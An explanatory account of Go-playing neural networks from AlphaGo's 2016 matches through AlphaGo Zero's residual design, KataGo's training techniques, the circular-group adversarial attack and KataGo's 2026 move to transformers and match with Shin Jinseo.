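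Huang's other suggestion was that the value network might have seen too few similar positions in training. This is plausible because the retrained network learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself. If AlphaGo seldom played such wedges, those games would contain few positions that follow them, and repeating the process would not have added many more. The retraining corrected the network's bias towards players who do not search, but it may have left this gap.

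The timing of the drop does not show which cause was responsible. If the refutation or its failure was too deep in the tree, the search would reach it only as the game moved closer to it. A value network that misjudged the shape would also recover only once the fight had become simpler. Huang said that the latest version solved the problem, and the note-taker understood that DeepMind had mostly just trained it further. That does not identify the cause either, because more training improves both the value network and the policy network that guides the search. DeepMind has not published a test that separates the two causes, or a full record of what the search examined at move 79.

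After its evaluation fell, AlphaGo played several moves that looked pointless, including threats that Lee could easily answer. *Wishful thinking*, by the developer of the commercial Go program SmartGo, offers an explanation. In some rollouts the opponent fails to answer a threat, so making the threat seems to raise the chance of winning, although it makes the position worse against a competent opponent. The value network could detect the loss, but it contributes only half of the evaluation. SmartGo avoids such moves by changing komi internally until it has a reasonable chance of winning again. AlphaGo could not easily do the same because DeepMind had trained its value network only for a komi of 7.5.

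Lee asked to play Black in the final game because he had already won as White. Redmond thought that AlphaGo's move 48 resembled the mistake in game 4, and by move 59 the program had let a group of its stones die. Fan Hui, who wrote DeepMind's official commentary, examined the program's data in *Game 5* and found that its estimated chance of winning had hardly changed. He concluded that, unlike in game 4, the program had not misjudged the position.

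The estimate alone is weak evidence, because the same value network had been wrong two days earlier. But Fan also found that the dead stones helped AlphaGo. Without them, move 60 at the bottom of the board would have failed, and AlphaGo used that move to build a strong position there. The estimate rose to over 70% by move 68 and 92% by move 144, while the commentators still could not agree on who was ahead.

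Lee resigned after 280 moves but still placed AlphaGo "at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). After game 4, he had said that he had found weaknesses in the program (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*).

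## Residual and combined networks, 2017, and what the early design had cost

AlphaGo Master, the next version the public saw, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, the last of them in January 2017. In May it beat Ke Jie 3–0 at a summit in Wuzhen, China, though by only half a point in the first game. By then DeepMind had submitted its paper on AlphaGo Zero, a still stronger program, and the paper was published that October.

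Master ran on a single machine with four TPUs, whereas AlphaGo Lee had used 48. Okun's report from Wuzhen on a talk by Silver gives one TPU, but a post in the forum thread *AlphaGo Retiring Only From The Public, Not From Research* says that Silver elsewhere gave the number as four. Silver said in the talk that DeepMind had trained both of Master's networks on games played by earlier versions of AlphaGo, because these were now the best games available. In the thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, the forum member pookpooi passed on notes from the talk, and another member considered whether the gain came from more self-play or from better training data for the policy network. DeepMind had also replaced the network's architecture, which neither explanation took into account.

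In the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues finally described both Master and Zero. The two programs share an architecture, a training method and most of their search. Master began training on human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made input features and rollouts. Zero started from random weights and used no human games, hand-made features or rollouts.

### Seventeen planes and a residual tower

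AlphaGo Zero receives 17 input planes instead of 48. Eight planes mark the stones of the player to move in the current position and the seven before it, and eight mark the opponent's stones in the same positions. The last plane gives the colour to move, as in the 2015 value network. The network needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating a position.

These planes also show where recent moves were played. A filter with a weight of 1 on the opponent's current stones and −1 on the opponent's stones one move earlier outputs a 1 only where the opponent has just played. The first layer can therefore recover the information in AlphaGo's "turns since" planes. Liberties, captures and ladders are much harder to compute, and the network has to learn them from its games.

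The first layer applies 256 filters of 3 × 3 points. After it come the residual blocks, each with two layers of the same size. If x is the input to a block and F(x) is what its two layers compute, the output is

y = max(0, x + F(x)).

Each layer inside F also applies batch normalisation, which rescales the values in every output plane to keep their average and spread stable during training.

Adding x back makes very deep networks practical. If all the weights in a block are zero, F(x) is zero and the block passes its input on unchanged, because x comes from a rectifier and is never negative. An extra block can therefore start by doing almost nothing and learn a useful correction later, whereas a plain layer has to learn even to copy its input. Depth also weakens the training signal in a plain network. If each layer passed back 80% of the signal, 7% would be left after 12 layers and less than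 0.02% after 39. The added x gives the signal a route around each block. Tian and Zhu ran into this limit in 2015, when their plain network became less accurate as they went from 12 layers to 16 and 17.

DeepMind called its two sizes 20 and 40 blocks, but counted the first layer as a block. The smaller network has 19 residual blocks, or 39 convolutional layers in all, and the larger has 39 residual blocks, or 79 layers. The weights of the smaller one add up as follows, leaving out biases and the few parameters of batch normalisation:

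| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 3 × 3 points × 17 planes × 256 filters | 39,168 |
| 19 residual blocks | 38 layers × (3 × 3 points × 256 planes × 256 filters) | 22,413,312 |
| Policy output | 256 × 2, then 722 × 362 | 261,876 |
| Value output | 256 × 1, then 361 × 256, then 256 × 1 | 92,928 |
| Whole network | | 22,807,284 |

The larger network has about 46 million weights. AlphaGo Lee's policy network had about 6.8 million, if its inputs matched those of 2015.

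After 18 layers of 3 × 3 filters, a stone in one corner can influence the output in the opposite corner. The new network therefore has information from the whole board at every point, with more than 20 layers left to process it. In the 2015 policy network, a stone could influence the output only up to 13 lines away.

The shared layers, or trunk, feed two small sets of output layers, which DeepMind calls heads. The policy head uses two 1 × 1 filters to reduce the 256 values at each point to two, and a fully connected layer turns these 722 numbers into 362 scores, one for each point and one for passing. The value head ends the same way as the 2015 value network. Together the heads hold less than 2% of the weights, so a program gets both the move probabilities and the value with about as much computation as one evaluation.

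### Training on the search's choices

AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee searched with a policy network that had learned from human games. In Master and Zero, the policy network learned from the search itself.

A search with 1,600 simulations usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. For each position, the program records how the visits were spread over the moves:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / (the sum of N(b)^(1/τ) over all moves b),

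where N(a) is the number of visits to move a and τ is a temperature setting. With τ at 1, π is simply each move's share of the visits. When the game ends, the program adds the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − (the sum of π(a) log p(a) over all moves a) + c‖θ‖²,

where p and v are the network's move probabilities and its value for the position. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by c = 0.0001, and it discourages large weights.

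Suppose the search gives three moves 960, 480 and 160 visits, so that π is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the network's probabilities p are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The policy part of the loss is then about 1.11. Its minimum is about 0.90, reached when the network matches the search exactly. Training changes each move's score in proportion to π − p, which here is +0.3, −0.3 and 0. If the network's value was 0.2 and the player won, the value part of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training also raises the value. Replacing π with 1 for the human's move and 0 for all others turns the policy part into the loss from the supervised stage of 2015.

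The new network then guides the next searches, which find better moves and supply better targets. Even at the end of training, the program plays much better with search than with the network alone. The finished AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move.

This gives much more information per game than the reinforcement learning of 2015, which used only the game's result. A 200-move game has one result but produces 200 sets of search probabilities, each showing which moves the network should make more or less likely in that position.

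DeepMind ran the following steps in parallel:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move, which take about 0.4 seconds.
2. The optimiser adjusts a newer network on batches of 2,048 positions, drawn from the latest 500,000 games.
3. After every 1,000 batches, the newer network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

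An equally strong network would pass that test by luck only about 2% of the time. A true win rate of 55% corresponds to a gain of about 35 Elo points, so progress came in many small steps.

Self-play needs variety, or the network would see the same openings over and over. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes noise into the network's probabilities for the position on the board:

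P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a),

where η is a random distribution that puts most of its weight on a few moves. If a move has a probability of 0.1% and the noise gives it 20%, its prior rises to about 5%, and the search examines it early. Moves that look absurd to the network, as Lee's wedge in game 4 probably did, can therefore enter the training games from time to time. Games stop early once the position is clearly lost, but DeepMind played a tenth of them to the end to check that the losing side would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

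DeepMind no longer had to limit training to one position per game. The 20-block run produced 4.9 million games in three days, or nearly a billion positions at 200 moves each, and training drew about 1.4 billion examples from them. Training therefore used each position about one and a half times on average, compared with 53 times in 2015, so the network had little opportunity to memorise results. The policy targets, which differ for every position, probably also helped prevent memorisation.

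The search follows almost the same formula as before but is simpler. Each thread immediately adds the new position to the tree, waits for the network to evaluate it, and passes the value back up the tree. The search uses no rollouts or placeholder probabilities.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it played AlphaGo Lee under the time limits of the Seoul match, using 4 TPUs against 48, and won all 100 games. That score alone implies a lead of at least about 600 Elo points, at 95% confidence. DeepMind then trained the 40-block network from scratch for 40 days, on 29 million games.

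### Separate or combined, plain or residual

Master and Zero changed both the network and the training, so DeepMind ran an experiment on the network alone. It trained four designs:

| | 12 plain layers | 39 layers with residual blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy and value networks | AlphaGo Lee's design | Two towers |
| One network with two heads | One tower | AlphaGo Zero's design |

DeepMind trained each design with the same loss on the same data, the final two million games of an earlier 72-hour Zero run. It then put each one into Zero's search and had the resulting players compete at five seconds per move.

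Residual networks predicted moves more accurately, had a lower value error and raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Combining the two networks made move prediction slightly less accurate, but it lowered the value error and added about another 600 points. Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain from combining to speed, and the larger part to training the shared layers for both goals, so that they learn features useful for both.

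Later publications repeat the two figures, usually without these conditions. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) and *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) both credit each change with "an increase of 600 ELO". *Learning to Play* describes the residual result as a comparison against AlphaGo, but the comparison included neither AlphaGo Fan nor AlphaGo Lee, and its plain, separate networks were new ones trained on Zero's games.

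That matters for estimating how much the design had weakened AlphaGo in 2016. AlphaGo Lee's networks were never trained on games as good as Zero's, and a network with three times the depth may benefit more from such games than a small one. The supervised results suggest that at least some of the advantage does not depend on such data. The 20-block network with two heads reached 60.4% accuracy on test positions from the KGS games, compared with 55.9% for DeepMind's plain 12-layer design.

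AlphaGo Lee averaged the value network's estimates with rollout results, which could partly compensate for the network's errors. Zero's search has no rollouts, so every value error feeds directly into the choice of moves. The gain from combining the networks came with a lower value error, so the same change might well have been worth less than 600 points inside AlphaGo Lee.

The comparison of plain and residual layers also changes two things at once, because the residual towers have skip connections and are much larger, with 39 layers instead of 12 and about three and a half times as many weights. Testing a 12-layer residual network and a 39-layer plain one would have separated the effects, but DeepMind reported neither. Skip connections are useful mainly because they make deep networks trainable, so it is reasonable to treat the two changes as one improvement. The result doesn't show that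 skip connections alone add 600 points. It also doesn't show that AlphaGo Lee could have gained as much by adding layers, and Tian and Zhu's experience suggests that it could not.

The plain towers may also have differed from the real AlphaGo Lee in using batch normalisation. Silver and colleagues describe them as 12 "convolutional blocks", and elsewhere in the paper such a block includes batch normalisation, which the 2016 paper does not mention. If the plain towers had it, they were easier to train than the networks they stood for, and the experiment does not measure what batch normalisation contributed.

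A residual network needs about three and a half times as much arithmetic per position, so it searched fewer positions in its five seconds, but it still came out far ahead. Combining the networks roughly halves the arithmetic, which speeds up the search. Doubling the hardware added about 50 points in AlphaGo's larger configurations of 2015. A doubling could be worth more to Zero, whose search depends more heavily on the network, but even if it added 200 points, most of the gain from combining the networks would still come from better value estimates.

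### The ratings

| Version | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| The same Zero network without search | not stated | 3,055 |

The 2017 network, evaluating each position once without search, was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had needed 176 GPUs and a full tree search. AlphaGo's 2015 policy network, also playing without search, was rated 1,517.

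One of the gaps can be checked against a long match. Zero is 327 points ahead of Master, for which the base-10 Elo formula predicts

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 0.87,

or 87 wins in 100 games. Zero won 89 and lost 11, and the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 81% to 94%. The formula misprinted in 2016 reappears in the 2017 paper and predicts 69%, well outside the interval. The prediction is a fair test because the ratings came from a tournament at five seconds per move, while the match gave each side two hours.

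A rating gap between two programs that have played each other is easier to trust than their estimated distance from human players, because versions of one program share weaknesses. If a program often misplays a certain kind of corner fight and its next version plays such fights correctly, the new version might beat the old one in 85% of games, a gain of about 300 rating points. A professional who seldom plays into those fights might lose to the old version 70% of the time and to the new one 72%, a gain of 17 points. Adding up the gains between many versions can produce a very high rating without much evidence that human opponents would notice the difference.

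To correct for this, Silver and colleagues added the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol and kept the earlier ratings of AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GNU Go. Lee won one game in five, which limits how far AlphaGo Lee's rating can rise above his. That score suggests a lead of about 240 points, so AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 implies about 3,500 for Lee.

The correction stops there because the ratings left out Master's games against people. Those games would have given only a lower limit on its rating, since it never lost. With 60 wins in 60 games, Master was probably at least 500 points stronger than its opponents. If those opponents were also rated around 3,500, the human games are consistent with any rating above about 4,000, and the remaining 850 points of Master's rating depend on games between programs.

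Handicap stones give another reason for caution. According to Okun, DeepMind found that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that Master could give AlphaGo Lee three. The Elo gaps are 595 and 1,119 points, so a stone is worth about 200 points in the first case and 370 in the second. pookpooi suggested that a stone may count for more among stronger players, who waste less of its value. Rating inflation from self-play could produce the same pattern. Silver also warned that a handicap between programs may not equal the same handicap against people. Professionals at the summit attributed this to AlphaGo's slack play when it is ahead, which means a version that receives three stones may give its opponent many chances to catch up.

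### Why the early versions were weaker

The published evidence on each possible cause is uneven:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 plain layers | Four-way comparison, on Zero's games and in its search | Over 600, with depth and skip connections together |
| Separate networks | Four-way comparison | About 600 |
| Value network trained on play without search | AlphaGo Lee's gain over AlphaGo Fan, along with other changes | Part of 595 |
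| Policy network trained on human moves | Human-trained and self-trained Zero networks | Large, but not measured on the early design |
| Human starting point, hand-made features and rollouts | Zero's lead over Master, along with other changes | Probably no more than 327 in total |
| Hardware during play | Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee with fewer chips | Not a main cause |

Only the two rating losses from architecture come from an experiment that changed only the network. Together they come to more than 1,200 points, but AlphaGo Lee and Master are only 1,119 apart, and Master also had better training data. Some of the discrepancy may come from the smaller number of chips Master used. Rating gaps may also be inflated between players that share a search and training data, as they are between successive versions of one program, and the gains from the two improvements may overlap when a program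 makes both. The figures are good evidence that architecture mattered a lot, but they can't be used to divide the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master into percentages.

DeepMind did not avoid the largest of these drawbacks because residual networks became public only in December 2015, two months after the match against Fan Hui and three months before the one against Lee Sedol. It could have used a shared network earlier, but its 2015 training method treated the policy and the value as separate tasks with separate data. In the new training loop, every position has a target for both.

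How much the weak value targets hurt AlphaGo Fan can only be inferred, because the 595-point gain came from all the changes DeepMind made for the Lee match.

Master shows that some parts of the early design that look like limitations did little harm. It started from human games, received the hand-made features and played rollouts, yet it was over 1,100 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Zero's further 327 points may not come from dropping these three things. Zero's final network had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days, but Silver and colleagues do not give the size or training time of Master's network. If Master's was smaller or trained for less time, that explains some of the lead. Any one of the three could also have helped Master while the others held it back, since the 327 points reflect only their combined effect.

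In AlphaGo Fan, by contrast, DeepMind's tests had shown that the features and the rollouts helped. The features made up for a network too shallow to count liberties reliably, and the rollouts made up for a value network that made too many mistakes. DeepMind could remove both once the network no longer had those weaknesses.

Human games did little harm as a starting point, as Master's results show, but they were probably a serious limit as the permanent source of the search's move probabilities. DeepMind tested something close to this by training a 20-block network of Zero's design on the KGS games alone. It predicted 54.3% of moves in a collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the 20-block network trained by self-play, yet the self-trained player overtook it within 24 hours and became much stronger. The self-trained network also predicted the winners of those games better,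 with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 (always predicting 0 would give 0.25).

This experiment held the architecture and the search constant, but the self-trained network also had about thirty times as many games, and its targets came from a search instead of single human moves. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of the changes in training, but not how much of the harm came from human style and how much from the small number of games.

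*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes most of the program's power and efficiency to the new algorithm, ahead of the single network and the removal of rollouts and features. The comparison with the human-trained network supports giving the algorithm a large share of the credit. But ranking the algorithm against the architecture would require a run of the new training loop with AlphaGo Lee's plain networks, and DeepMind published none. In its only experiment on architecture, the single network accounted for a gain of about 600 Elo points.

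More chips during play would not have made up for the early versions' weaknesses. According to Silver and Hassabis's chart, AlphaGo Fan's chips were rated at over 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Lee's at about 10,000, while Master and Zero needed a small fraction of either. In training, though, the early versions probably did lack computation. Assuming 200 moves per game, Zero's three-day run took about 1.6 trillion network evaluations, each with roughly 8 billion multiplications. The 30 million games for AlphaGo Fan's value network took about 6 billion evaluations of a network with a sixth of the arithmetic, so Zero's self-play used more than a thousand times as much computation. At the 4.8 milliseconds per evaluation that DeepMind measured in 2015, its 50 training GPUs would have needed almost five years for 1.6 trillion evaluations of even the smaller network. Processing positions in batches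 would have shortened that considerably, but a training loop with a search at every move would still have been a far larger undertaking than anything DeepMind attempted for the match against Fan Hui.

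## Go networks after AlphaGo, 2018 to 2026

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's design but not the program, and few others had the computing power to train it. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, spread the work over volunteers' computers. His open-source program Leela Zero, first released in October 2017, copied Zero's residual network and training loop almost exactly. The volunteers trained progressively larger networks, ending with one of 40 blocks and 256 filters, the size of DeepMind's largest. The project closed in February 2021, and its website now directs visitors to KataGo.

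David Wu released KataGo in February 2019, using computers supplied by his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. Until 2026 it kept Zero's convolutional residual network and search-based training, though many details changed. In Go Magic's podcast conversation *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says DeepMind deliberately kept its system simple to show how much the basic method could do. That left many easy improvements for others to find.

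### A summary of the whole board

One of Wu's first changes was to how information crosses the board. Even in the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, information needed 36 of the 39 layers to travel from one corner to the opposite one and back. Many local decisions, such as whether to start a ko or how much risk to take, depend on distant parts of the board.

KataGo's answer was global pooling, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes in detail. In two or three of the residual blocks, the network sets aside some of the planes and calculates the average m and the maximum M of each one over the whole board. A fully connected layer turns these numbers into one correction for each remaining plane k, which the network adds at every point i:

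h_k(i) becomes h_k(i) + the sum over the pooled planes j of (a_kj m_j + b_kj M_j) + e_k,

where a, b and e are learned weights. (KataGo trains on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, so it also supplies each average multiplied by a factor for the board size.)

Suppose one pooled plane has a 1 at every point where the player could make a ko threat and a 0 everywhere else. If there are six threats on the board, the plane's average is 6/361, or about 0.017, and its maximum is 1. If there are none, both are 0. The correction can therefore raise the score of starting a ko in any corner when threats exist, and this takes only a single layer.

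Unlike the pooling that Tian and Zhu had found harmful, this kind keeps the full 19 × 19 grid and adds a summary to it. The summary contains no positions, so it can show that the board has six threats but not where they are, or whether two distant stones belong to the same chain. For that, the network still has to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

### Territory, score and the saving in computation

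Wu also addressed the shortage of game results that had forced DeepMind to generate 30 million games for its first value network. KataGo learns more from each game by predicting who will own each point and what the final score will be. Schraudolph and colleagues had trained their 1994 network on ownership, and later researchers had used such targets with recorded games, but Wu was apparently the first to publish their use in a training loop like Zero's. If the network expects to win because it judges a corner group to be alive, and the group dies, the result alone shows only that the prediction was wrong. The ownership errors are large in that corner and small elsewhere, so training corrects the network's evaluation of that corner.

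For each point, the ownership error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the actual owner. KataGo averages this over the board and gives it the same weight, 1.5, as the error in predicting the winner. It uses two errors for the score. The first falls as the network gives the exact margin a higher probability. The second compares cumulative probabilities and grows with the distance between the predicted and true margins, so if the true margin is 3 points, a confident prediction of 13 produces ten times the error of a confident prediction of 4.

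KataGo also varies the size of its searches. A policy network learns best from large searches, because a small one seldom departs from the network's own first choice. A value network benefits more from additional games, even if the moves are slightly worse. At the start of training, KataGo therefore searched a quarter of the moves with 600 simulations and the rest with 100. Only the large searches became training examples. The average was 225 simulations per move, so the same computation produced about 2.7 times as many games as 600 simulations on every move would have, but a third fewer policy examples.

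KataGo also separates exploration from what the policy network learns. In Zero, random noise sometimes leads the search to try a good but unlikely move, which it then drops after one bad evaluation. KataGo gives every such move a minimum number of simulations, the square root of 2PN, where P is the move's prior with the noise included and N is the total number of simulations so far. With a prior of 5% and 600 simulations, the minimum is about eight. If the move turns out to be bad, KataGo subtracts these forced simulations before training so that the policy network does not learn to play it.

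Wu measured the effect of each technique by removing it from a training run of about two days. The version with all the techniques reached a rating of 1,329 on a scale used only for these tests.

| Technique removed | Elo points lost | Training time needed for the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs, including liberties and ladders, and two rules about passing | 161 | 1.55 times |
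| Searches of varying size | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply, as in Darkforest | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration with corrected targets | 53 | 1.25 times |

Global pooling helped little early in training and more later, so a longer test would probably have shown a larger gain. AlphaGo Zero used no hand-made features, but the third row shows that such features still considerably reduce the training needed.

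KataGo's main run took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo had used about 74 GPU-years on the same type of chip, roughly 50 times as much. The final KataGo was also slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both programs used 1,600 simulations per move.

The techniques in the table account for a factor of about nine if their effects multiply, which was not tested. Wu attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure, and suspects that his short runs underestimated the gains. Starting with a small network probably helped too. By Wu's measure, KataGo's first network, with 6 blocks and 96 filters, needed one twenty-fourth as much computation per evaluation as the final one.

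Unlike AlphaGo, KataGo uses its predicted score as a secondary goal, so it can keep looking for strong moves when it has given its opponent a large handicap. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, ELF and similar programs play badly when giving large handicaps, and handicap play is one reason for KataGo's popularity.

According to KataGo's own training history, the network finished in June 2020 was more than 700 Elo points stronger than the one from the 19-day run, and well ahead of Leela Zero's best 40-block networks. Volunteers have since taken over the self-play, and by August 2024 the main network was still convolutional but had grown to 28 blocks with 512 filters.

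### Circular groups

In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo had a major weakness despite this strength. They kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it.

The attacking program used a training loop like Zero's, but it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search chose the attacker's moves with its own network and predicted the replies with KataGo's. The method therefore requires KataGo's outputs for any position, but not its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

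The first successful attack exploited a scoring rule. KataGo passed too early, while dead stones that computer rules count as alive were still on the board, and lost on points. A later attack that did not depend on scoring won more than 97% of games against KataGo, even when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. Between two programs playing ordinary Go, that win rate would correspond to a lead of about 600 Elo points, but the attacker was a poor player that had learned one trick.

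The attacker makes a small group in KataGo's area, lets KataGo surround it with a large connected ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring is now losing liberties, but KataGo's network still evaluates it as safe. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring, and then loses dozens of stones at once.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online, without computer help during play. The attack also worked on programs that the attacker had never trained against. The research group's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among those vulnerable to circular groups. All five used convolutional networks.

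Nobody is sure why networks misjudge these groups. Wu points out that loops break a rule of thumb about eyes. An eye is normally false if the opponent holds two or more of the four diagonal points around it, because the surrounding stones are then not properly connected and the owner may have to fill the eye to save some of them. But if two chains form a ring and meet at two such false eyes, each chain touches both eyes. Each chain then has two liberties that the opponent cannot fill, so the whole ring lives. This shape, called a two-headed dragon, also surprises people when they first see it.

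Another possible cause is double counting. A convolutional network can count a long chain's liberties only by passing partial counts along the stones. In a chain with two ends, each stone can add the count from its left to the count from its right without counting any liberty twice. In a ring, both counts include the same liberties, so a ring with six liberties could look as if it had twelve. This conjecture would explain why KataGo goes so long without defending its ring.

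### Is convolution to blame?

Wu's first remedy was to create positions with circular groups by hand and add them to KataGo's training. KataGo now correctly judges the great majority of the positions it used to misjudge. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because liberties, eyes and ko fights can combine with loops in too many ways for the examples to cover.

Researchers from the group that found the attack tested how well such defences hold. They trained new attackers against KataGo after it had learned from the hand-made positions, and these still beat it using circular positions. They then ran many rounds in which the defender trained against each new attack. The final defender resisted the original attack, but a new variant trained with 26% as much computation as the defender beat it in 90% of games. Another variant, trained with 5% as much, won 81% but worked less well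 when the defender searched more.

The group's last test replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer connects distant points directly, through an operation called attention. If x(j) is the list of values at point j, the new values at point i are

y(i) = w(i, 1) x(1) + w(i, 2) x(2) + … + w(i, 361) x(361),

before some further processing. The weights w(i, j) add up to 1, and the network computes them from the contents of the two points. A convolution uses fixed weights and combines only nearby points. Global pooling covers the whole board but gives every point the same average. Attention gives each point its own average, in which the stones that matter to it can count most. It needs one weight for every pair of points in each layer, which is affordable on a Go board.

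The original circular attack, trained only against convolutional networks, also beat a transformer, which suggests that the weakness does not come from convolution's short reach. The group had trained the transformer by self-play and estimates that it plays just below superhuman level with 32,768 simulations per move.

This is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause. Self-play training is the more likely cause, since strong programs hardly ever build large rings against each other and the network has to extrapolate from ordinary groups. A transformer trained on similar games can learn the same faulty rule. However, the test used only one transformer, which was weaker than KataGo, so it does not show that the architecture makes no difference.

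Results from 2025 suggest that attention makes some difference. Researchers built a network that alternated residual and transformer blocks and played it against four KataGo networks on the full board. It won 60.9% of games, compared with 53.6% for an all-residual network, a gain of about 50 Elo points. A circular attack succeeded against the mixed network 24% of the time, down from 70%. The mixed network also recognised ladders in 80% of cases, up from 59%. Attention therefore seems to reduce errors involving distant parts of the board, but the remaining vulnerability to the circular attack is still a serious weakness in a program that no human can otherwise beat on even terms.

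### KataGo's move to transformers

Chess programmers switched to transformers earlier. Leela Chess Zero, which grew out of Leela Zero's code, has used them since 2022. Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post* cites the project's report that its best transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than its best convolutional network when both played without search. Such a gap can shrink with search, because search can correct the weaker network's mistakes.

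KataGo followed in 2026. Its training website dates the first official version with transformers to 29 July and describes the transformer models as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". On 25 August the project uploaded the first of these models to its main training run and began switching self-play to them, so transformers now also generate games for training the next networks.

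AI Sensei, a game-analysis service, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that switching to KataGo's strongest transformer made its analysis significantly stronger at essentially the same speed and with the same number of simulations. The new network also misreads complicated fights less often. The gain therefore does not come simply from slower, larger networks. The announcement is written for customers and gives no ratings.

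Go researchers still use convolutional networks. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) uses AlphaGo Zero's smaller residual tower, without its normalisation layers and with only two input planes. The paper's aim is to test a training method, and a well-known network is convenient for that. The strongest open Go program stopped using convolutional networks in 2026, ending a period that began with Leela Zero and KataGo. The strength of KataGo's new networks does not show that they resist circular-group attacks, and the earlier transformer test gives no reason to expect that the change of architecture alone solved that problem.

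### Shin Jinseo against KataGo, July 2026

KataGo's last large test before its transformers came out was a match against Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player. They played three games in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. Shin took Black and began each game with two handicap stones, worth roughly 17 points.

The time limits also favoured Shin. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reports that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing during Shin's turns. KataGo therefore had about 37 minutes for the final game, which lasted 221 moves. AlphaGo could search during its opponents' turns.

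Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (이, 2026). He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, taking the match 2–1.

Shin won by protecting his lead and did not need a circular group. In the second game, he chose a long, well-known corner sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He survived a difficult middle game, during which he briefly thought he was losing. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes the third game as a calm contest for territory, with no large fight in the centre, in which Shin built up a wide area from move 80 and then counted carefully to the end. Avoiding fights makes sense in a handicap game against a program that reads them out better than any human, because the weaker player starts with a lead to defend.

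According to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), the second game made Shin the first professional to beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published on 5 September, covers the same match, since it cites the Korea Economic Daily on the game of 21 July. Its claim that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo that day is too broad, because he had already won on 19 July and Pelrine had beaten KataGo many times in 2023 without a handicap, using the circular trick.

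Judging by this result, the gap between KataGo and the best human was around two stones under these conditions, but three games give only a very rough estimate. Two wins in three are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. KataGo would have searched much more with equal time or permission to think on Shin's turns, and the gap might have been wider. Other professionals had done very badly against KataGo at two stones, so the gap to a typical professional is certainly larger.

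Even so, the gap is smaller than the ratings of Go programs would suggest. DeepMind had estimated that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three stones, and AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1 without a handicap. If handicaps between programs carried over to people, a program of Master's strength should have been able to give Lee more than three stones. KataGo never played Master, and Shin may well be stronger than Lee was, since professionals now train with KataGo. But the match supports Silver's warning that a handicap between programs may not carry over to games against a human.

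It also showed that a program's estimate of its winning chances is a poor guide to how a human opponent will do. At the start of the third game, KataGo estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99%, because a two-stone advantage would almost always be enough if KataGo played both sides. Shin had just lost one game with the same advantage and nearly lost another.

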